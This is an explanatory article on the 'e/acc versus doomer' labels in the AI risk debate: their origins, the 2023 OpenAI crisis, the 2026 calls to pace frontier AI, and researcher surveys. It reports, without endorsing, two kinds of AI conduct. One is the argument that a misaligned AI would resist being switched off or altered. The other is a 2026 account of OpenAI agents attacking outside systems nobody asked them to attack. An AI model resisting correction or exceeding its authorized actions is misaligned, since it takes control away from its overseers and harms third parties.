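# The "e/acc versus doomer" framing and the tone of the AI risk debate

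## The two camps and their names

The "e/acc versus doomer" framing presents the argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence as a contest between two camps. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is an online movement that began in 2022 and whose members want AI built as fast as possible. The "doomers" think AI is likely to end in catastrophe, and their name comes mostly from their opponents. The framing developed on tech Twitter, the loose network of engineers, founders, investors and researchers who argue about technology on Twitter (X since 2023). By the end of 2023, newspapers were using it to explain events inside AI companies.

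The camps disagree about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Those who worry about this risk argue that developers may one day build a system far more capable than any person. If its goals differed from human goals, it would have reason to stop people from switching it off or altering it, since either would keep it from reaching its own. People would then face an opponent that could out-plan them. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that a very intelligent machine need not want to preserve itself.

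For most of its history, AI risk was a topic for a small circle. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's early 2024 essay in The New Atlantis on the mood in Silicon Valley, goes back to 2005, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began to focus on the subject. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute. The discussion moved from a blog, Overcoming Bias, to the forum LessWrong, home of the rationalists, an internet community devoted to clear reasoning. People in tech supported this work, she writes, more from goodwill than from serious engagement. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, founders and investors suddenly had money and careers at stake in the question. They already argued on Twitter, and e/acc came out of Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms that anyone could join.

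### How e/acc began

The founders of e/acc described its origins in a Twitter Space in early 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Two anonymous accounts, "Beff Jezos" (a play on Amazon founder Jeff Bezos) and "bayeslord", had been talking at three or four in the morning to rooms of five to twenty people. By Jezos's account, they bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism.

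Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research community whose members use evidence and calculation to find the most effective ways to help others. Some take highly paid jobs so they can give the money away. Many came to rank AI among the world's most important problems because they reasoned that it might cause human extinction, which would also prevent future generations from existing. EA had money and standing in tech in early 2022, and its best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November.

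"EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," Jezos said in the Space. He thought an account called Zesty had come up with the name. It joins the first word of "effective altruism" to "accelerationism", an older body of theory, associated above all with the philosopher Nick Land, that calls for speeding up capitalism and technology until they transform society. The movement's style also plays on EA, since effective altruists and rationalists argue in long, careful posts. Bayeslord said that he and his friends were too busy to write "50,000 word lesswrong rebuttals", so they posted bare principles and let sympathizers refer to them across Twitter. He thought that being hard to pin down had left critics less to attack, though he said this was unintentional. Jezos remembered more of a plan. He described e/acc as "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", built to cheer up talented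 friends who had despaired of the future. Both men were explaining a success after the fact, and such accounts tend to overstate how much was planned.

Effective accelerationism launched publicly in May 2022, when Jezos tweeted "Introducing effective accelerationism", an announcement he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". A newsletter post appeared the same month under four pseudonyms, including his and bayeslord's. According to The New Atlantis, Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry who belongs to neither camp, called the group "absolutely bonkers".

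In July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter far from equilibrium tends to rearrange itself to capture and disperse energy. They conclude that the universe favors whatever captures more energy: life, then intelligence, then large organizations such as firms and states. On this view, capitalism is also a form of intelligence, because competition moves resources toward the organizations that use them best.

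The two of them get from there to AI policy using Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result in population genetics. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. They apply this to companies and technologies, arguing that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety. They conclude that the best response to a new technology is to let the free market find uses for it. They contrast this with the "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking).

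The weak point in this argument is that a tendency in physics does not establish what people should want. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* compared the reasoning to a doctor declining to treat a cancer because the patient's body would feed the ecosystem. The line that caused the most alarm was that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Jezos expected intelligence to move into machines in order to spread to the stars, and did not mind. Bayeslord insisted that e/acc did not oppose work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, but he also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

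Few people probably joined e/acc because of its ideas about thermodynamics. Asparouhova points out that much of the enthusiasm came from technologists who did not work on AI, and she explains it as a reaction to a decade of public hostility toward their industry.

### Where the labels came from

"Doomer" is much older than the debate over AI. It caught on around 2005 on forums about peak oil, the idea that oil production would soon pass its maximum and industrial society would then break down. In one thread that February, a user sorted the best-known posters into optimists, moderates and doomers, and defined "doomer" as meaning "its all over for the human race". People were already disputing the word a month later. One poster told another that he could not be a doomer, because nobody who thought effort futile would have written a book and hundreds of posts. Hemenway (2010) wrote in *The Origins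 of Peak Oil Doomerism* that many in that community disliked the label, but conceded that a lot of them did have "an apocalyptic bent".

The word "doomer" gained a second meaning in 2018, when users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon man in his twenties who had stopped trying. A year later, commentators were applying it to people who had given up on stopping climate change. By the time the word entered the AI debate, it could mean someone who forecasts disaster or someone who has lost the will to act. The second meaning poorly describes people who campaign to prevent the disaster.

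The first use of "doomer" about AI is hard to date, but the word was in circulation by early 2023. In the Space, Jezos spoke of friends who were "completely doomerpilled because they read too much lesswrong or yud", "yud" being Yudkowsky. He was still using the word for a mood that people pick up, close to its meaning in the 4chan cartoon. By early 2024 it had become the name of a faction, and the British magazine Prospect wrote that thinkers who believe AI could destroy humanity "are known as 'doomers'". Many of the people given the name object to it, but others have adopted it, including Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates* and billed himself as "AI DOOMER" in the title of a 2025 episode.

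Far fewer people have adopted "decel" for themselves. It is short for "decelerationist", and Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, presumes that it also puns on "incel", internet slang for a man who is involuntarily celibate and bitter about it. The variants "doomercel" and "safetycel" make the pun obvious. In the 2023 Space, the speakers used "decel" for people who want top-down control of technology, and Jezos treated slowing things down and seeking control as the same goal. Accelerationists went on to apply it more widely, to advocates of shrinking the economy, timid employees of big technology firms and anyone who wanted AI slowed. City A.M.'s *Inside the techno-optimist cult influencing OpenAI's Sam Altman* explained it to London business readers as a term for supporters of AI regulation, including President Biden.

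"Safetyist" is milder. One speaker in the Space used it with suspicion, saying that certain "AI safetyists" drift toward total surveillance run by whoever seems cleverest. Asparouhova uses it neutrally in The New Atlantis. The people it refers to usually say that they work on AI safety, which describes a job or field rather than the creed that "safetyist" implies.

The term p(doom) came from the worried side itself. It uses probability notation to express how likely a person thinks AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. A programmer, Tim Tyler, seems to have been the first to write it, in a 2009 LessWrong comment. It stayed an in-joke and a shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and senior scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to speak publicly about the danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has put his figure at zero, Dario Amodei, who runs the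 AI company Anthropic, has said 25 percent, and Yudkowsky's figure is above 95 percent. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years at a mean of 14.4 percent and a median of 5 percent. The figures are rough, since people rarely state which outcomes they count, over what period, or whether they assume that someone builds AGI first. There is also no agreed figure at which a person becomes a doomer.

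People used all of these words partly as badges. During 2023, people including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, began adding "e/acc" to their display names and bios. In *E/acc rising*, a December 2023 essay, Santiago Cortés counted at least seven offshoots of e/acc with their own labels and quoted a Twitter user who called the habit "pronouns for tech people". Cortés thought many ordinary users adopted the tag hoping to be grouped with figures like Andreessen and Tan. Such a label shows more about whom a person wants to be associated with than about what that person believes. In one informal Twitter poll, self-described accelerationists split about evenly between left and right.

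### How the pairing spread

For its first year e/acc was a niche joke with a following. What carried it and its opposite into general use was a run of events in 2023:

- **March.** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Bengio and Elon Musk.
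- **May.** The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, put out a statement warning of the "risk of extinction from AI". Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, so the people sounding the alarm now included the people building the technology.
- **October.** Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- **November.** OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the 17th. He was back within days.
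- **December.** Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The same month Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, warned a defense conference against "effective acceleration".

Andreessen's October manifesto gave the accelerationists a billionaire's endorsement. In the Space earlier that year, he had said he was not sure whether he was "a full effective accelerationist", and had called himself an un-ironic one, but the manifesto showed no such hesitation. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, says he praised the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he credits to Land, as a force that lifts humanity in an "upward spiral" unless someone restrains it. His sharpest claim is that people who hold AI back are no better than murderers, because AI would have saved lives. White notes that the doctrine serves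 Andreessen's interests as an investor in technology companies. Fortune (2023) quotes another critic, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, who expected such "withering contempt" to turn the public against growth.

The OpenAI crisis did more than anything else to establish the pairing in the press. Two days after Sam Altman's dismissal, Lichtenberg (2023) opened a report in *Fortune* with "the land of the acceleratonists and the doomers". *The Economist* ran *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) under the line "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance". The story also called the board's reasons unclear. TechCrunch, a technology news site, published a guide to "doomers", "decels" and related terms.

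There was little evidence that two philosophies had clashed inside the company. The Free Press reported that two of the board members who moved against Altman supported effective altruism, but that shows the views of only two people. It also put almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to resign in the e/acc camp, though their threat showed only that they wanted Altman back, possibly out of loyalty or concern for their shares. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI*, a newsletter explainer from the time, gives a more believable explanation, which is that the story took hold through rumor because the board never properly explained its actions. White objected that the press had fallen into a trap, since there were "far more than two sides", and she pointed to researchers who study the harm AI already does.

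After Forbes identified Verdon as the person behind the Beff Jezos account, he carried on under his own name. He told the magazine that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of Beff Jezos was "what gets algorithmically amplified". The account had about 67,000 followers at the time.

The labels outlasted the events that spread them, and by 2026 they had entered national politics. A Canadian member of Parliament had pressed a committee witness for a yes or no on effective accelerationism, according to openparliament.ca, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had taken to calling people who warn about AI "doomers."

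## What a camp label does to an argument

Some people who worry about AI dislike the word "doomer" even when nobody means it as an insult. They say it makes everyone reason worse, including the people it describes. Someone who expects AI to end badly has drawn a conclusion from evidence and could revise it. Once others call that person a doomer, the conclusion starts to look like a character trait, and people discuss what sort of person makes such a forecast instead of the forecast itself.

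This argument depends on several claims about how people behave, and some of them hold up better than others.

### Belief and identity

*Keep Your Identity Small* (Graham, 2009) argues that discussions go wrong when the topic becomes part of who people are. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, uses this to explain why online discussions of religion fail so reliably when discussions of JavaScript or baking don't. He rejects the explanation that religious questions have no definite answers, so nobody can be proved wrong, because some political questions do have definite answers, such as what a policy will cost, and people fight over those just as uselessly. Whether a topic can be discussed productively therefore depends on who is discussing it. An argument about a battle goes badly if citizens of the countries that fought it are present, but not if the battle took place in the Bronze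 Age, because nobody would know which side to take. Graham advises people to apply as few labels to themselves as possible.

Graham offers observations but no data, and he overstates his case when he says people can "never" argue fruitfully about their identity. People do leave churches and political parties, sometimes because of an argument. He makes an exception for labels like "scientist", which commit a person to following the evidence rather than to a particular belief. "Doomer" and "e/acc" don't qualify, because each implies a particular conclusion.

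Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, raises a different objection in *Shape Your Identity Or It Will Shape You*. He agrees that people get defensive when someone challenges their identity, but he thinks identity is unavoidable and that pretending otherwise doesn't solve the problem. This seems right about AI. A researcher who has spent ten years trying to prevent a catastrophe is attached to the idea that one is coming, whatever anyone calls her. That leaves a more modest version of Graham's point, that a label adds to an attachment people already have.

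People tend to believe what those around them believe, so those with high and low estimates of p(doom) end up in separate social circles, and anyone who changes their mind can become the odd one out. One critic of the word "doomer" admitted reacting with surprise when people gave an unexpected p(doom), and regretted the pressure this put on them. An effective altruist who co-founded an AI startup reported that a prominent member of the movement had responded on X with the words "sellout and traitor".

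The tribes probably formed before the labels, mainly because people on Twitter perform for their followers, and would have formed under any names. But a label still makes an argument easier to dismiss, since waving off "a doomer" takes less work than finding the mistake in an estimate. An experiment could separate the label's effect from the tribe's by showing people the same argument with and without a label on the person making it.

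### Who does the labeling

Critics also complain that "doomer" mostly comes from outsiders, often hostile ones. During the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, Matt Parlmer, the founder of General Fabrication, wrote a post telling "Doomer people" that everybody was now ready to "bounce you out of polite sane person company for quite some time". Lichtenberg reports that Marc Andreessen reposted the thread. Parlmer used the word to mark people for exclusion, and his warning didn't address whether AI is dangerous. The rhyme with "boomer" doesn't help, because younger people were already using that word to dismiss people without answering them.

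One decent reply is that groups do adopt names that others gave them. Some rationalists don't mind "rats", and people at AI safety organizations in Berkeley, California, have used "doomer" among themselves just to refer to a set of views. Reclaiming a word removes the insult, but it doesn't address the worry that a belief has become an identity. If anything, a person who adopts the name proudly has more to lose by changing their mind.

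The other reply is that people need a name for the movement. One critic of the safety movement pointed out that its members spend tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program, so others will naturally talk about them. People could say "AI safety", but Eliezer Yudkowsky had disowned that term, and his own replacement never caught on. The critic preferred a rude name to an inaccurate one. That is a fair reason to use the label for an organized campaign, but a much weaker one for applying it to someone who has only given an estimate. Safety advocates have readily labeled their opponents too, with terms such as "AI risk denier".

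The name "e/acc" raises a different problem, because its members chose it. Some of their defenders say it doesn't mark out a camp. When Forbes identified the man behind the pseudonym Beff Jezos, the tech commentator Mike Solana protested that e/acc was not even a movement, "just a funny, technologically progressive meme". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and fears it could kill everyone, rejected this. He replied that people sharing a meme do not put loyalty badges in their bios, write several manifestos, treat everyone who disagrees as an enemy or demand that others declare which side they are on.

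One of his readers objected that groups of people who share a meme do all of those things. That is true, and it makes the dispute over the word "movement" seem rather empty. Solana's description may well fit how many people first adopted the label, but Mowshowitz was describing how some of them used it afterwards, which matters more for the quality of an argument. He thought that anyone who asked "are you pro-acceleration or a doomer?" had almost certainly taken the accelerationist side already, since a neutral person would have asked a better question. In the same post he used a label of his own, calling e/acc a "Waluigi" of effective altruism, after the Nintendo villain who is a twisted copy of the hero Luigi.

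### How inexact the words are

People who defend the word "doomer" say it refers to something real. One of them listed a high p(doom), an expectation that AI will become very dangerous before it has changed the world much, and a picture of advanced AI as a highly rational agent. These beliefs often go together, and "pessimist" would capture only the first. It would also include people like Timnit Gebru, who is pessimistic about AI but scathing about talk of extinction.

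A name is only useful if people agree on what it covers, however, and with "doomer" they don't. When one of the word's critics asked a few people at a party what it meant, the answers included:

- someone whose p(doom) is about 80 percent or higher
- anyone who thinks the danger is worth worrying about, even at 5 percent
- a particular circle of researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, such as Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

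These definitions are very far apart, though they come from only a few guests at a party. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an online explainer, also separates people who find extinction plausible enough to make sacrifices to prevent it from people who find it highly probable. It puts many AI researchers and the heads of AI companies in the first group.

The size of the "doomer" camp depends greatly on how the word is defined. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. If a risk estimate of 5 percent and some concern are enough to make someone a doomer, the word describes most of the profession, but if it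 takes an estimate of 80 percent, it describes a minority with an unusual view. A speaker can label someone a doomer using the broad definition, then attribute to them the beliefs of people who fit the narrow one.

The same thing happens to e/acc. Its critics' most damaging charge is that it welcomes the end of humanity, and they can point to Jezos's lack of "allegiance to the biological substrate". Mowshowitz read Jezos as accepting human extinction if machine minds came after. But he added that only a small minority of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, perhaps 15 percent, had endorsed that position in surveys. He did not describe the surveys, so the figure is rough. Even if the true figure were twice as high, the charge would be false of most people who use the label.

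Some readers dispute the charge against Jezos too. They say he expects markets to steer AI toward good outcomes, so he doesn't believe that acceleration would lead to extinction. If they are right, he and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens if AI is built quickly, not about whether human survival matters, but the label doesn't show which kind of disagreement it is.

### Four people in two camps

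An invented example makes it easier to see what gets lost. Here are four people with opinions on three subjects:

| | Chance of an AI catastrophe | What to do about AI | Nuclear power and gene-edited crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 50% | Slow it down, because it could kill everyone | In favor |
| Omar | 50% | Build it fast, because a rival country would be less careful | Against |
| Ines | 2% | Slow it down, to protect jobs | Against |
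| Tom | 2% | Build it fast, because the benefits are huge | In favor |

Which of these four people count as doomers and which as accelerationists depends on the test. If the test is what they want done about AI, Ruth and Ines are doomers, and Omar and Tom are accelerationists. Each camp then has one member with a p(doom) of 50 percent and one at 2 percent, so both average 26 percent, and Ines counts as a doomer even though she thinks doom is very unlikely. If the test is p(doom), Ruth and Omar are the doomers, and Ines and Tom are the accelerationists, though nobody's views have changed.

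Any two of these people agree on exactly one of the three subjects, so Ruth has as much in common with Tom, her supposed opponent, as with Ines.

Sorting people into camps also hides what might persuade them. If researchers found a reliable way to control very powerful AI, Ruth would have much less reason to want it slowed, but Ines would still worry about jobs. If the rival country signed a treaty that inspectors could enforce, Omar would lose his reason for hurrying, but Tom would not see why a treaty was needed. Each of them has a different crux, a point of disagreement that would change their conclusion if settled. Someone who lectures "the accelerationists" about the dangers of AI is telling Omar something he already believes.

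Real opinions are more correlated than those in the example, where knowing one tells you nothing about the others. Suppose instead that half of all people have a high p(doom), that nine in ten of those want AI slowed, and that nine in ten of the rest don't. Someone who guessed a person's p(doom) from their policy view would then be right nine times in ten. That's accurate enough to describe a group, but when talking with one person, it's still better to ask what they think.

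The labels are probably least accurate in the last column. "Decel" suggests opposition to technology in general, but Mowshowitz insisted that he, Yudkowsky and almost everyone else he knew who feared extinction were far more enthusiastic about nuclear power than the public. He was speaking for his own friends, so he may have exaggerated. But if he was even roughly right, the word misdescribes the typical member of the group.

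### People who fit neither camp

Ruth has a real counterpart in Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis of November 2023. That August he had posted, "I'm a doomer and I'm basically e/acc on literally everything", with one exception, the attempt to build human-level AI. Waite (2023), in *Doomer vs Accelerationist*, a guide in the magazine Dazed to the "two tribes" fighting over AI, reproduced the post and used Shear as an example of a doomer, even though he had placed himself in both tribes. Vice also quoted the post and presented him as breaking with the accelerationists.

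Those descriptions were of some use, since Shear did want AI development slowed, and OpenAI's employees needed to know that about their new boss more than anything else. But a reader who knew only that he was a doomer would have guessed wrong about his attitude to nearly every other technology, and might have guessed wrong about his p(doom). According to 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*, he put the chance of an AI apocalypse between 5 and 50 percent. That whole range meets the loosest definition of doomer heard at the party but falls short of the 80 percent definition.

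The philosopher Nick Bostrom is also hard to place in either camp. He is one of the most influential theorists of extinction from AI, yet in a paper on when to build superintelligence he mostly favored rushing ahead. Haggstrom writes that this was something of a shock to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. The paper's subtitle limits it to "mundane considerations for existing people", so a reader can accept its conclusion on those terms and still think that other considerations, such as the interests of future generations, weigh against rushing.

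In September 2026 the people running the leading AI companies became the largest exception. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow down how fast they make their models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In the same essay, he makes about as good an argument for acceleration as anyone in e/acc has made. He predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

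Several of Dario Amodei's rivals agreed with him within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter and now runs an AI company himself, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, though he said the details needed work. But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. It also quotes Altman's explanation that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

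Accelerationists call anyone who wants AI slowed a "decel". By that definition, three of the four best-known builders of advanced AI had just joined the fourth in becoming decels, though they were still building it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which puts him at odds with people who want a halt.

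Amodei describes this as a response to changed evidence, though the two-camp framing makes it look like a change of sides. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and he compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models were advanced enough for extra time to be useful. Someone could reject this reasoning, and critics of his company have an obvious reason to be suspicious of it, but those who objected to the label "doomer" wanted people to be able to follow this kind of reasoning without first asking which camp it came from.

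In January, Amodei (2026) told readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. By September he was complaining that people accused Anthropic of "doomerism" for warning about the risks. He and his accusers were using the word for two different faults, and a person could easily have one without the other.

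Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, the former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks said, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favor the companies being regulated. His dare is a reasonable test of whether they mean it. Alexander answers the broader suspicion that the warnings are self-serving by pointing out that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to enrich. That is good evidence that they didn't invent the fear for profit, though a sincere person can still favor rules that suit their business.

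Sacks and Amodei are closer on China than you would expect from the labels. Sacks was among those arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei agrees that it could, and writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. They differ partly on how big that lead is and how much of it is worth giving up for safety.

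## Whether the two-camp framing polarized the debate

People who say that talk of e/acc and doomers polarized the AI debate can mean any of four things:

- Opinions about AI moved further apart.
- Opinions became more sorted, meaning that separate views came in bundles and knowing one of a person's views predicted the rest.
- People on each side came to dislike and distrust the other side more, whatever happened to their opinions. Political scientists call this affective polarization.
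- People came to think the two sides were further apart than they are. This is false polarization.

Any of these can happen without the others. For example, Sacks and Amodei agree that slowing down could let China catch up, yet Sacks suspected Amodei of trying to get favorable regulation.

Sorting can increase even if the number of people holding each opinion stays the same. Suppose 100 people answer two yes-or-no questions, whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and whether governments should slow it down, and each question splits them 50 to 50. If the answers are unrelated, 25 people give each of the four possible combinations, and the correlation between the answers is 0. Now suppose 40 of the 50 people with mixed answers change one answer each, so that 45 people say yes twice, 45 say no twice and 10 stay mixed. The correlation rises to 0.8, but each question still splits the group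 50 to 50, so a pollster who asked only one of them would find no change.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. To show that opinions moved apart, a researcher would put the same question to the same kind of people before and after the framing spread, and look for more answers at both ends of the scale. To show sorting, a researcher would ask several questions and check whether the answers became more correlated over time. Researchers usually measure dislike with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel toward a group from 0 to 100. To detect false polarization, a researcher would ask people in each camp to guess the other camp's answers, then compare the guesses with the real ones.

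The baseline measurement should ideally predate May 2022, when e/acc launched, or at least November 2023, when the OpenAI crisis put the two camps in the newspapers. Even then, a rise in polarization wouldn't prove that the framing caused it, because so much else changed between those dates.

### What participants noticed

Much of the case against the framing relies on testimony from participants in the debate. In early 2024 one member of the rationalist community described a growing worry about a "culture-war-like tribal conflict" between AI safety circles and e/acc, mostly on Twitter. The writer worried mainly about their own side, where they saw tribal habits "slowly beginning to set in". The writer argued that rationalists had stayed out of earlier culture wars by ignoring provocations, but that they cared a lot about this subject and about what outsiders thought of them. The writer feared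 that the conflict could damage the community's judgment, and possibly future AI policy, and suggested that safety advocates publicly correct bad arguments from their own side.

In the replies, one person advised leaving Twitter altogether and drew a lesson from *Don't Look Up*, a film in which a scientist loses her temper on television while warning about a comet. Another marked that comment down for treating fiction as evidence. At least in that discussion, people still expected sound evidence from their own side.

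Zvi Mowshowitz called e/acc a "Waluigi" of effective altruism, meaning an inversion of it, and thought this accounted for much of e/acc's toxicity. He added that America's two main parties are also inversions of each other to some degree. In December 2023, he wrote that the argument had been bad before but had been far worse in the month since the OpenAI crisis. It saddened him to be fighting people he agreed with on most important subjects outside AI.

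This is decent evidence that dislike existed, since people generally know when others are insulting them. It's weaker evidence that dislike was growing, because people notice more insults when a subject is in the news, and Mowshowitz was a frequent target. It's weaker still as evidence of what caused the dislike, because his theory of why accelerationists might be hostile to effective altruists doesn't depend on anyone using the word "doomer".

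One of Mowshowitz's readers raised the possibility of false polarization. The reader thought Mowshowitz had misunderstood Beff Jezos's position despite spending a great deal of time on it, and blamed the misunderstanding on the tone of the debate. The reader may be wrong, since Jezos's writing supports more than one interpretation. But false polarization could easily develop in a debate where attentive people can't agree on what the other side believes.

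Old posts would be better evidence than anyone's memory. A researcher could pick accounts that were already arguing about AI before May 2022, then compare how often and how rudely they replied to people they disagreed with, before and after the labels spread. Adding accounts that argued about some other technology would help show whether the AI debate was unusual.

### Whether researchers' opinions moved apart

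*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, provides something close to a before-and-after measurement for AI researchers. The team surveyed 738 researchers in the summer of 2022, just after e/acc launched, when few people had heard of it, and 2,778 in October 2023, the month of Andreessen's manifesto.

In both years, the survey asked researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

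Between the two surveys, researchers' answers moved slightly away from both extremes. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the median stayed at 5 percent. The average could have fallen even if the spread had widened, but the share of researchers who gave that outcome at least a 10 percent chance also fell, from 48 to 38 percent. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, which could have distorted the comparison, though researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers.

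The 2023 survey also included a question close to the one that supposedly divides the camps. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

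About four in five researchers chose one of the three middle options, whereas a profession split into two camps would have clustered at the ends. Three times as many wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower progress, so the view closest to e/acc was the more popular of the two extremes.

Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so someone whose only reason to hurry is to beat a less careful rival might well have answered "somewhat slower".

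Nearly two thirds of researchers also gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, so a debate between people who expect paradise and people who expect extinction would leave out most of them. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to the extremely bad one, and among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to the extremely good one.

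Both surveys came before the OpenAI crisis, so they can't show the effect of the press coverage. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, which came after the crisis, 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, compared with 70 percent in 2023 and 49 percent in 2016. Over half gave extinction or something similar at least a 10 percent chance, compared with between 41 and 51 percent in 2023, depending on the wording. These results show no sign that the profession turned against safety work because accelerationists made fun of it. However, the overall shares could stay steady even if individuals moved in opposite directions.

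Another question comes closer to measuring what researchers thought of worried people. In 2022, 59 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research, compared with 55 percent in 2023. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the general public, so this is a poor measure of how they felt about "doomers". But if researchers' contempt for worried people had risen sharply over that year, the figure would probably have gone up.

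The main limitation of the surveys is that they covered AI researchers, while the framing spread on tech Twitter among founders, investors and engineers, many of whom have never published at a research conference. Their opinions may have moved apart while those of researchers did not. The surveys make it unlikely that e/acc's first year divided the AI profession, but they didn't measure whether it divided the people who were reading e/acc posts every day.

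### Whether opinions come in bundles

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field examined whether experts sort into camps. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds came from academics and fewer than a tenth from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

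The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Experts who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

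The clusters sound a lot like the two camps, but they are groups of beliefs rather than people. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Sensible reasoning would also produce some of the links, since anyone in either camp who thinks an off switch will always work has a good reason to think the danger is overstated. The few safety researchers in the sample had such distinctive views that they may have strengthened the correlations by themselves. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

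The same experts agreed on a good deal. Seventy-seven percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The second statement is about as close as the survey comes to an e/acc slogan, and people in industry rejected it slightly more firmly than safety researchers did. The groups were so small that the difference may well be due to chance.

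Field also asked respondents to read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found that the passages barely changed their opinions. Field thought people might be defensive about their worldviews. That could be true, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a modest change.

Because the survey was run only once, it can't show whether the clusters tightened after 2022. Field writes that online debate had begun to turn "tribal", citing name-calling such as "doomer" and "accelerationist", but the survey didn't measure this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that little work has systematically mapped the full spectrum of views among experts and the public. The project's monthly surveys are meant to fill that gap and could show people sorting into camps as it happens, though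 they started too late to cover e/acc's rise.

### Whether AI became a party question

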